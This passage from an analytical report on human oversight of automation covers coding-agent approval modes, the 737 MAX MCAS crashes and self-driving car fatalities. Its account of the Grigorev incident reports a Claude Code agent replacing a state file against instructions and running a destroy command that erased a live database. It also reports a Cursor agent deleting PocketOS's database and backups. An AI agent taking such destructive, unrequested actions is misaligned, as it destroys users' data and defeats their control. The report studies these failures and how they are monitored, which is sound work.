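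The description of the first incident mentions a busy morning and an alert like thousands of others, and nothing in it suggests that the operator was suspicious. If something had made this alert look odd, the supervisor would have a fair point, because the operator had the authority to wait and could have got the information with one call. Without such a sign, following the supervisor's advice would mean consulting somebody about every alert, which the plant could not sustain.

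The supervisor's argument also applies to himself. He could have mentioned on his way out which container he had just filled, which would have taken a few seconds and required no one to be suspicious. The dairy's managers could do even better by having the control room display show, next to the alert, when each container was last refilled. An operator who saw "filled 30 minutes ago" beside "empty" would have a good reason to stop, and his degree of blame would be high if he flushed anyway. His unique influence would still be close to zero, because the display would change his response to only about one alert in 3,900.

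## Software agents: from approving each step to watching the run

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read files, edit code and run commands. The user types a request, such as fixing a login page, and the agent proposes a first action, perhaps searching the project's files. If the action needs permission, the agent displays the command and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. Once the user approves, the agent runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model generates the next proposal. This continues until the agent finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it.

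With automatic approval, the agent no longer waits for permission, and each command runs unless the user interrupts. The model, tools and commands stay the same, but the user's role changes from approver to monitor. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user can make this change with a keyboard shortcut.

Even a user who approves every command makes few of the detailed decisions. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed each decision to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred. Users with the most expertise in a task had the longest sequences of actions, about 12 per prompt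 compared with five for novices, so a long unattended run doesn't by itself indicate that the user lacks expertise.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents on five levels by the role they leave to the user. It illustrates every level with the same model, the same tools and the same request, for research on the economic impact of generative AI.

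| Role | What the user does | What the user can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help | Everything |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent | The plan, the division of tasks and the agent's output; can take over at any time |
| Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | The plan and the results, but only by asking the agent to revise them; can pause it |
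| Approver | Supplies missing passwords, resolves failures and signs off on consequential actions | The actions that come up for approval, and sometimes the list of actions that require it |
| Observer | Reads the activity log | Nothing, except by shutting the agent down |

Feng and colleagues' "approver" has less control than the name suggests. In Baum and Laux's terms, this user is in the loop only for the few actions that the agent submits for approval, and the rest go ahead by default. The user's control therefore depends largely on whether the agent submits the right actions, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard for an agent to determine which actions are consequential. They also worry that users who have lost interest will approve whatever the agent submits.

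A user who runs Claude Code on automatic approval has a role between observer and consultant. They may have nothing to approve, like an observer, but can interrupt with a correction halfway through, like a consultant.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, since a very capable agent can still ask before every step. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools the agent can use. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all night unattended. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels to help companies classify the risk of their in-house agents, and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. However, a company can't determine from the level alone whether an agent can reach a live database, because the levels measure autonomy and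 not access to tools.

### How approval and interruption change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users' supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. It compares interactive sessions from people who signed up after 19 September 2025, grouped by how many sessions each person had completed. By default, Claude Code asked these users to approve each action manually. Those with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

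More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong.

The comparison has a few weaknesses. Anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February must have averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other users from the start, in which case experience explains only part of the trend. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some people may be changing a default setting they never liked.

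A second dataset, of about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, shows a similar pattern. A person was involved in some form in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and in 67% on the most complex. A model also classified these actions, and it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures as upper bounds.

### Whether users lose control or aim it better

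More interruptions could mean that users are watching closely, or that they have handed over too much and must keep rescuing the work. Their reasons for interrupting only partly show which. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Many interruptions are therefore ordinary steering and don't indicate that an accident was about to happen.

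The number of interruptions is also hard to interpret on its own. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this fall as good news, and the higher interruption rate among experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be correct, but then a change in the count doesn't show whether control is improving. We would need to know how many harmful actions went through without an interruption.

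It also matters how much control users had when they had to approve every step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are presumably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a plainly dangerous command.

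The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89.0%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

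The testers were working in a test environment, where approving a bad command did them no harm, and people protecting their own data would probably check commands more carefully. The experiment also comes from Anthropic, which was announcing the feature that did well in it. To support the result, the company cites real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The mode wasn't assigned at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

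Users do refuse requests when they can judge what they are being asked. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of the individual permission requests. Rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a better version, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to what the agent plans to do than to each command it uses. A developer who reads the finished code closely may still be careless about the commands that produced it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied these two kinds of checking separately, although coding agents require both from the same person.

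On this evidence, most users who switch to automatic approval probably lose less control than the change of role suggests. They no longer approve each action, but they weren't exercising much judgment over individual commands anyway, and they can give more attention to the direction of the work. The evidence doesn't support extending this conclusion to rare, destructive commands. Anthropic's experiment compared approvers with an automated check and didn't test people watching an automatic run, so we don't know whether someone watching would have caught more or less than 13.6%.

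Nearly all of these figures come from one company studying its own product, but outside researchers are beginning to collect their own records. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) assembled 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. *SWE-chat* (2026) distinguishes between corrections, outright rejections and reports that something is broken, which would be more useful than a single count of interruptions. However, both rely on developers who made their sessions public.

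Many users have stopped approving commands. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests. In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. In auto mode, the automated check approves actions while the user monitors the run. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving them. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on.

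### The deleted course database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data engineering and related subjects. On the night of 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live database behind the courses while he was watching. Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, gives a detailed account, and he added to it later in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

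Grigorev was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, databases and networks in the cloud. Terraform records everything it manages in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes whatever that file lists. He wanted to move a new website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. To save perhaps $5–10 a month, he added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, although the agent had recommended keeping the two separate. He also ran the agent in a mode that skips permission requests.

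Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build all of it again. He expected five or six new resources and saw about a hundred. He interrupted the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates. According to the interview, he also told it to leave production alone and to show him a list first. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. He didn't notice. When some duplicates proved hard to delete, the agent proposed running "destroy" instead, and he thought this made sense.

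The command deleted the servers, the network and the database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. It also deleted the automatic backups. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see from his account and restored it 24 hours later.

Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake couldn't have deleted the database by itself. With the new state file still in place, "destroy" would have removed only the duplicates. The command reached the course platform because the agent had swapped the files.

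Grigorev had authorised the agent to delete duplicates, and he let it use "destroy" to do so. He writes in his post that he didn't stop the command, but according to Rootly's summary he approved it. The first account makes him a monitor and the second an approver, but the difference hardly matters here, because he believed the command was safe and would almost certainly have approved it if asked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) observes that developers have to assess both what an operation will do and whether it fits the task they delegated. "Destroy" fitted the task, but Grigorev was wrong about what it would do.

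An approval step could have helped earlier in the evening. In the interview, Grigorev says that Terraform was already building while he was still taking in the number of resources. If the agent had waited for his approval, he could have refused before it built anything, leaving no duplicates to clean up. An approval step helps when the user can see that something is wrong, as Grigorev could from the long list of resources.

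Grigorev could have seen a similar list before the deletion. Terraform normally shows what it is about to delete and waits for the user to type "yes", but his timeline describes the command that did the deleting as an "auto-approve" one, which skips that confirmation. He had the authority to stop the command and, as far as we can tell, enough time, but he lacked the information that the confirmation step would normally have given him.

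### Who accepted responsibility

Grigorev wrote that "this incident was my fault", and he told Rootly that he doesn't blame Claude. He seems largely right about his own part. He teaches Terraform, he had turned down the safer setup, and the first interruption had shown him that the state file was a problem. In the interview, though, he pointed out that he would never have unpacked the old state file into the working folder and then run "destroy" himself. The agent did something he hadn't asked for, against his instructions. His fault was mainly in setting things up so that such an error could reach the live database.

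To remedy this, he turned on deletion protection and set up backups outside Terraform, with a nightly test that they can be restored. In the post, he says that agents no longer run Terraform commands, and that he reviews every plan and carries out every deletion himself. For Terraform, he is again an operator in Feng and colleagues' sense. In the interview, he puts more emphasis on limiting what an agent can access, because a capable agent can often find a way around a blocked command.

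When damage happens too fast for anyone to stop, limits on access are the only human control left. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes such a case at PocketOS, a maker of software for car rental businesses. Cursor, a coding tool running one of Anthropic's models, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single request to the cloud provider Railway. PocketOS founder Jer Crane blamed the agent, Railway's interface and an industry that he said markets AI safety faster than it delivers it. Crane could argue more plausibly than Grigorev that nobody could have intervened during the run. But TechSpot reports that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure rather than in a test environment, and that was a human decision.

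The AI companies' contracts assign responsibility to the user. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users are responsible for all actions that the service takes on their behalf, and accept that those actions may not work as intended. As far as the law allows, Anthropic limits its total liability to the greater of $100 and the user's last six months of payments. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for what the company's agents do and for "providing oversight appropriate to the task", which includes setting limits and reviewing actions.

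Setting limits is a reasonable duty for users, since they have time to do it properly before the agent starts. A duty to review the agent's actions is more doubtful, because Porter and colleagues require duties to be achievable, and Anthropic's own testers missed more than 86% of the dangerous commands they were shown. A provider that knows this can still make the user liable by contract, but it can't fairly treat every missed command as the user's negligence. The contract also covers only the user and the provider, so it doesn't settle what either owes a student whose homework has disappeared.

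## The Boeing 737 MAX: pilots as the backup for a function they had not been told about

Unlike Alexey Grigorev, who knew that an agent was working on his servers, the pilots of Lion Air flight 610 had not been told in their manual or training about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function that could repeatedly push down the nose of their Boeing 737 MAX. A faulty sensor activated MCAS shortly after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed after another false sensor reading, killing all 157 people on board.

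Both crews had the authority to disconnect the motor that MCAS used. In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would deal with any unwanted activation immediately.

### How MCAS moved the stabiliser

The stabiliser is the small horizontal wing at the tail. Its angle, called the trim, determines whether the nose tends to rise or fall when nobody touches the control column. If the trim is too far nose-down, the pilots have to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level.

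The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. This is the angle of attack, which the aircraft measures with one sensor on the left and one on the right. Boeing added MCAS to counter the tendency. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how the original version worked:

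1. MCAS could act only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted.
2. If one sensor's reading rose above a threshold, MCAS ran the trim motor to lower the nose.
3. When the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the trim switches on their control wheels.
5. If they did so and the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again.

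With a working sensor, lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack, so the process ends by itself. A faulty sensor can give a high reading however far the nose drops. MCAS then never reaches the third step, and after each correction the pilots have only five seconds before it activates again.

The crew could end the cycle by using two cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor. This also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so they then had to turn a wheel by hand. Boeing's procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", a trim motor that keeps running when it shouldn't, called for using these switches.

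MCAS is hard to place on the ten-level scale because it acted without asking or notifying anyone, as a level 10 system does, yet the pilots could override it. They were monitors in Baum and Laux's terms, but they had none of the preparation an overseer needs.

### Lion Air: one crew landed and the next did not

The day before the Lion Air crash, engineers in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and the installation test didn't reveal the error.

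On the next flight, to Jakarta, the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn that the aircraft is close to stalling, ran from take-off to landing. MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose. After countering it several times, the captain turned off the motor with the cutout switches. He turned it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and switched it off for good. FlightGlobal reports that the Indonesian investigators thought knowing about the new sensor may have helped this crew. They also called the captain's decision to continue to Jakarta "highly unusual". After landing, the crew reported the disagreeing speed and altitude readings but not the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches, so the crew of flight 610 took over the aircraft the next morning without the information that would have helped them most.

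Their stick shaker started as the nose lifted off the runway. Within a minute, the first officer had told the captain that the displays on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. The captain asked for the unreliable-airspeed steps, which pilots are supposed to know by heart. The first officer didn't respond, and took more than three and a half minutes to find the written checklist and start reading it.

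MCAS first ran when the pilots retracted the flaps, nearly two minutes after take-off. The captain trimmed the nose back up and asked for the flaps to be extended again, which kept MCAS off for almost two minutes. Nothing on the voice recorder suggests that the pilots connected the flaps with the nose-down trim, and they retracted the flaps again without discussing it.

MCAS then activated 21 times in a little over five minutes, and the captain countered it every time. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading the checklist and answering air traffic controllers, who kept giving him new headings. The captain had a flight attendant call one of the passengers, an engineer, to the cockpit.

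The captain then asked the first officer to take control. In the last 54 seconds of the recording, the first officer trimmed up for about ten seconds in total, while MCAS trimmed down for more than twenty. He had to increase his pull on the control column from 65 pounds (29 kg) to 93 (42 kg). When he exclaimed that the aircraft was going down, the captain, who was talking to a controller, told him it was okay.

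Recovery stopped being practicable within a narrow period, though the exact second can't be identified. At the handover, the stabiliser trim was at 5.4 units, down from 6.6 before take-off (lower numbers mean more nose-down). The aircraft was still controllable, and using the cutout switches would have ended the problem. About 40 seconds later, the trim was at 1.3 units, and pulling the control column with more than 80 pounds of force didn't stop the descent. In the final ten seconds, the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute from about 3,500 feet, so even the right action would probably have come too late.

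### Ethiopian 302: the right switches with the wrong trim

The Ethiopian crew recognised the trim problem much faster. Times in the table start at the first MCAS activation, about a minute and a half after take-off.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 76 seconds before | The left sensor's reading starts to go wrong, soon reaching 74.5 degrees while the right one shows about 15; the stick shaker starts |
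| 37 seconds before | The autopilot engages on the third attempt, then disconnects after 32 seconds |
| 0 | MCAS runs for nine seconds and moves the trim from 4.6 to 2.1 units; the captain pulls with about 90 pounds (41 kg) |
| 14 seconds | The captain trims up for two seconds |
| 22 seconds | MCAS runs again, until the captain stops it by trimming up for nine seconds |
| 38 seconds | The first officer suggests the cutout switches and the captain agrees; the trim is at 2.3 units |
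| 81 seconds | An overspeed warning starts and continues to the end |
| 116 seconds | The first officer tries to trim by hand and says it isn't working |
| About 190 seconds | The crew appears to turn the motor back on, and trims up twice, very briefly |
| About 200 seconds | MCAS runs for five seconds and the nose drops |
| 224 seconds | The recording ends |

The crew chose the right switches within 38 seconds. But the trim was still far below its take-off setting of 5.6 units, and cutting off the motor removed the easiest way to correct it. For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots held the nose up with an average pull of 94 pounds (43 kg). The nose rose when both pulled and sank when only one did, so the first officer had to help pull on the column while also working the radio and trying to trim.

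The engines stayed near take-off power throughout, and the aircraft exceeded its speed limit of 340 knots. The high speed probably made trimming by hand harder, because it increased the force of the air on the stabiliser.

The pilots nevertheless climbed to more than 6,000 feet above the airport. They could still have reduced power, and for about ten seconds after the motor came back on, a longer press of the trim switch would have helped. After the last MCAS activation, the nose went from roughly level to almost eight degrees down in three and a half seconds. Pulling with up to 110 pounds (50 kg) of force didn't bring it back up. If we have to choose a point of no return, that activation is the most plausible one.

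### An assumed pilot response as a safety feature

Before an aircraft can carry passengers, its manufacturer must show the regulator what would happen if each important system failed. The manufacturer rates each failure by how severe its effects would be, from "minor" through "major" and "hazardous" to "catastrophic". A more severe rating brings stricter requirements for equipment, procedures and training.

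Boeing ranked unwanted MCAS activation as "major", meaning it might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. It kept this ranking in 2016, after extending MCAS to lower speeds. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed in making the ranking that the pilots would respond in time. Boeing therefore relied on the pilots for some of the protection that a second sensor or a clearer warning might have provided, because a failure that the crew can be trusted to correct needs less protection from the equipment.

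Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without unusual skill or strength. It also assumed that they would take "immediate" action to trim away the extra force on the column, and would follow memorised procedures. The NTSB's report doesn't define "immediate" in seconds. On the accident flights, the captains first pressed the trim switch 11 seconds (Lion Air) and 14 seconds (Ethiopian Airlines) after the stabiliser began to move.

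According to FlightGlobal's *Boeing wrongly assumed pilots would quickly trim out MCAS*, Boeing expected pilots to pull on the column and then trim enough to remove the force. The Ethiopian captain pulled, but his first trim input removed very little of the force.

Boeing tested its assumptions with pilots in a simulator, but the test was much easier than the real failure. It moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause MCAS to activate. The test pilots therefore had no stick shaker and no conflicting speed or altitude readings, so the moving trim was their main problem. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect the pilots' response.

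Boeing's reasoning may have a further problem. Boeing expected pilots to recognise "continuous" nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser, but MCAS moved the trim in bursts and stopped whenever the pilots used their switches. The Lion Air captain's corrections worked 21 times in a row, so the fault could easily have looked like a nuisance he had under control.

Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found in 2002 that manufacturers had no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. In 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to develop tools for testing assumptions about pilots, and to require displays that show which action is most urgent.

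### Authority and the ability to intervene

*Using Task Descriptions with Explicit Representation of Allocation of Functions* (Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the work assigned to a person from the person's authority, meaning what they are allowed to do. By this definition, the pilots' authority did not change during either flight. From take-off to impact, they were allowed to trim, extend the flaps, reduce power and disconnect the motor.

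The crews' ability to intervene did change, and each crew lacked something different. The Lion Air captain had more than five minutes, and his corrections kept the aircraft flyable, but he had no explanation for what he was correcting. The manual didn't mention MCAS, and the aircraft had no working alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors.

The Ethiopian crew should have known more than the Lion Air crew, because nine days after the Lion Air crash the FAA had ordered a change to the flight manual. The change described the repeated nose-down trim that a false sensor reading could cause, and told pilots to set the trim cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there. The Ethiopian pilots set the switches quickly, but by then they were short of time and physical strength, and they did not leave the switches there.

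Both crews also had too many warnings to sort through. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can narrow pilots' attention and delay their response. It compares the crashes to the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which a series of failure messages didn't help the crew work out that the speed probes were blocked. These pilots were fully occupied, often with the wrong problem, and hadn't lost vigilance through long, uneventful monitoring.

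Bouzekri and colleagues interpret the ten-level scale to mean that, in systems that allow a veto, the computer is responsible if nobody vetoes and the human is responsible if somebody does. This rule fits the Lion Air crash poorly. The captain overrode MCAS more than twenty times and each override helped, so it would be odd if overriding it made him responsible for the crash. We need to know whether he had a fair chance to understand that he should disconnect the motor, which we can't learn from the number of vetoes.

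### How far the pilots were at fault

Investigators disagreed openly about the Ethiopian crew. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), the Ethiopian authorities blamed Boeing alone and called the final dive "unrecoverable". US and French investigators harshly criticised the Ethiopian report. The NTSB (2022) published its own comments, which it described as an unusual step, because Ethiopia had left them out of the report.

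There is a serious case against the pilots. The Ethiopian crew kept the engines near take-off power through more than two minutes of overspeed warnings. Although the revised manual said to leave the trim motor off, they apparently turned it back on and then hardly used it.

The Lion Air crew made mistakes too. According to Malaysiakini, the Indonesian investigators found that the first officer had done poorly in training and couldn't perform tasks he should have memorised, and that the captain hadn't briefed him properly before handing over control. Most importantly, the previous crew had landed the same aircraft with the same fault.

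The crew was also not at its best. BloombergQuint's *On Malfunctioning Max, Captain Had the Flu and Copilot Was a Sub* reports that the captain was coughing repeatedly before take-off and that the first officer had been called in at 4 a.m. The captain was experienced, however, with more than 5,000 hours on the 737.

Better flying would probably have prevented both crashes, but that doesn't make Boeing's assumption any more reasonable. A safety assessment has to cover the crews that airlines actually use, including a captain with flu and a first officer with a weak training record. Only one of the three crews that faced this failure landed. Three flights are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but the NTSB noted that none of the crews, including the one that landed, responded as Boeing had assumed.

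The NTSB was therefore consistent in faulting the assumption in 2019 and objecting in 2022 to a report that blamed only Boeing. A designer has to consider what most crews will do, while an investigator also has to consider what the particular crew could have done. The Lion Air captain fares quite well on the second question, because he controlled the aircraft for as long as he was flying it and nobody had told him about MCAS. The Ethiopian crew fares less well because they had a written warning, though a paragraph in a manual is a poor substitute for simulator practice.

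### Who answered for the crashes

The Indonesian investigators faulted the design and certification of the MAX as well as the pilots, and said the previous flight should have led to an investigation (Anchorage Daily News, 2019). They addressed recommendations to seven organisations, including Lion Air, Boeing, the FAA and the Indonesian regulator. One investigator told reporters that nine things had contributed to the accident, and that it might not have happened if any one of them had been absent. If he was right about each of the nine, all of them would have the maximum degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's measure, whether or not anybody was at fault.

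Boeing had by far the most time to prevent the crashes, and its redesign shows what it could have done. Under the changes Boeing announced, MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser so far that the pilots can't override it with the column. The last change helps the crew most, because they can pull the nose up without first working out why it went down. The FAA shares responsibility for the original design, since it approved the safety assessment and its guidance allowed the assessment's assumptions. But prosecutors accused Boeing of misleading the agency.

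In 2021, the US Justice Department criminally charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by deceiving the FAA about MCAS. It did not charge the company over the deaths, and it agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid a settlement and improved its compliance.

To count as crime victims, the families still had to show that the deception had harmed the people on board. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), by the families' own lawyer, says that they did. They argued that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes. This argument links Boeing's conduct to the deaths through the pilots' lack of information, so it is more convincing for Lion Air than for Ethiopian 302, whose crew had at least the revised manual.

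WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025, the Justice Department proposed a new deal without a guilty plea, arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing, and in November O'Connor dismissed the charge.

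He did so reluctantly. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he thought the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to reject it. Boeing agreed to pay another $444.5 million into a fund for the victims' families and a $243.6 million fine, and to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. A federal appeals court refused to revive the case in March 2026, and Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, reports that it declined in May to rehear the case. Boeing has not been convicted on this charge.

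Civil claims are separate. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes one family preparing to ask a federal jury in Illinois for damages in the third such trial over the Ethiopian crash.

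## Two drivers who were meant to be watching: Tempe 2018 and Key Largo 2019

Boeing relied on two trained pilots to correct a failure in flight, but a company that automates most of the driving usually relies on one person, who has little to do for most of the trip and may have had no training. In Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. In Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran a stop sign and killed Naibel Benavides Leon. Both drivers had been looking down shortly before the crash.

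Arizona prosecutors charged the Tempe driver but brought no case against Uber, whereas a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million even though it assigned the Key Largo driver two-thirds of the fault.

### Tempe: detected early, but never as a pedestrian

The Uber car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's sensors and software, which did all the driving along a route mapped in advance. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Uber required her to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. This made her a monitor in Baum and Laux's sense.

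The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and camera footage.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What path it predicted | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way | Vasquez had just looked down |
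| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Stationary, or along the next lane | |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The software recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second |
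| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | An alert sounded, and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Vasquez turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software kept losing track of her movement. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, as Herzberg did, although Uber trained its operators to expect such pedestrians and the operators encountered them routinely.

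### The brakes that Uber had switched off or delayed

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could recognise pedestrians. Uber had set them to switch off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the car missed her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product. But Thatcham Research in the UK got a similar result on a closed course, where a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably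 before hitting it.

Uber's replacement was weaker. Its software defined an emergency as a hazard that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity) or braking that increased faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it waited one second before braking or alerting the operator. Uber added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the pause, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gently, even if braking harder would have made the collision less severe.

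A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the limits on braking mattered more than the pause. If the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact and let the braking build up at 5 m/s³, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 24 mph.

Uber fixed most of these problems within nine months. It changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's systems could stay on, removed the pause, and made the software keep an object's location history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. On the night of the crash, Uber was relying on Vasquez to handle the emergencies that its software could not.

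### Key Largo: one person on the accelerator, Autopilot still engaged

George McGee was driving his own car, a 2019 Model S, along a two-lane rural road. He had switched on Autopilot, which could steer, brake and accelerate, but he was still responsible for supervising it. According to *Benavides v. Tesla*, McGee said that its cruise control limited him to 45 mph on that type of road. He pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph.

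"I was driving, I dropped my phone, and looked down," he told police, as quoted in Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). The car went past the stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had got out to look at the sky and were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

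The two sides disagreed about what Autopilot could still do once McGee pressed the accelerator. Neither side disputed that Autopilot stays engaged when the driver does this, according to a footnote by the judge quoted in CleanTechnica (2025). But Tesla contended that accelerating beyond the set speed disables some features, in particular emergency braking.

If Tesla is right, McGee changed his own role by pressing the accelerator. He now controlled the speed himself, so the car had dropped from level 2 towards level 1 on the SAE scale. He testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid a collision, so he seems not to have understood that pressing the pedal could remove that protection.

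### How long a driver needs to stop

Both drivers could have stopped in time only if they had reacted early enough. The time they needed is:

time needed = reaction time + speed / (2 × deceleration)

This is how far ahead the obstacle has to be, measured in seconds of travel at the original speed. The 2 is there because a car that brakes steadily to a stop averages half its original speed, so it covers half the distance it would have covered without braking. The table assumes a driver reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6.9 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

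| Speed | Distance covered while reacting | Distance covered while braking | Total | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 mph (Tempe, when the software recognised an emergency) | 29 m | 27 m | 56 m | 2.9 s |
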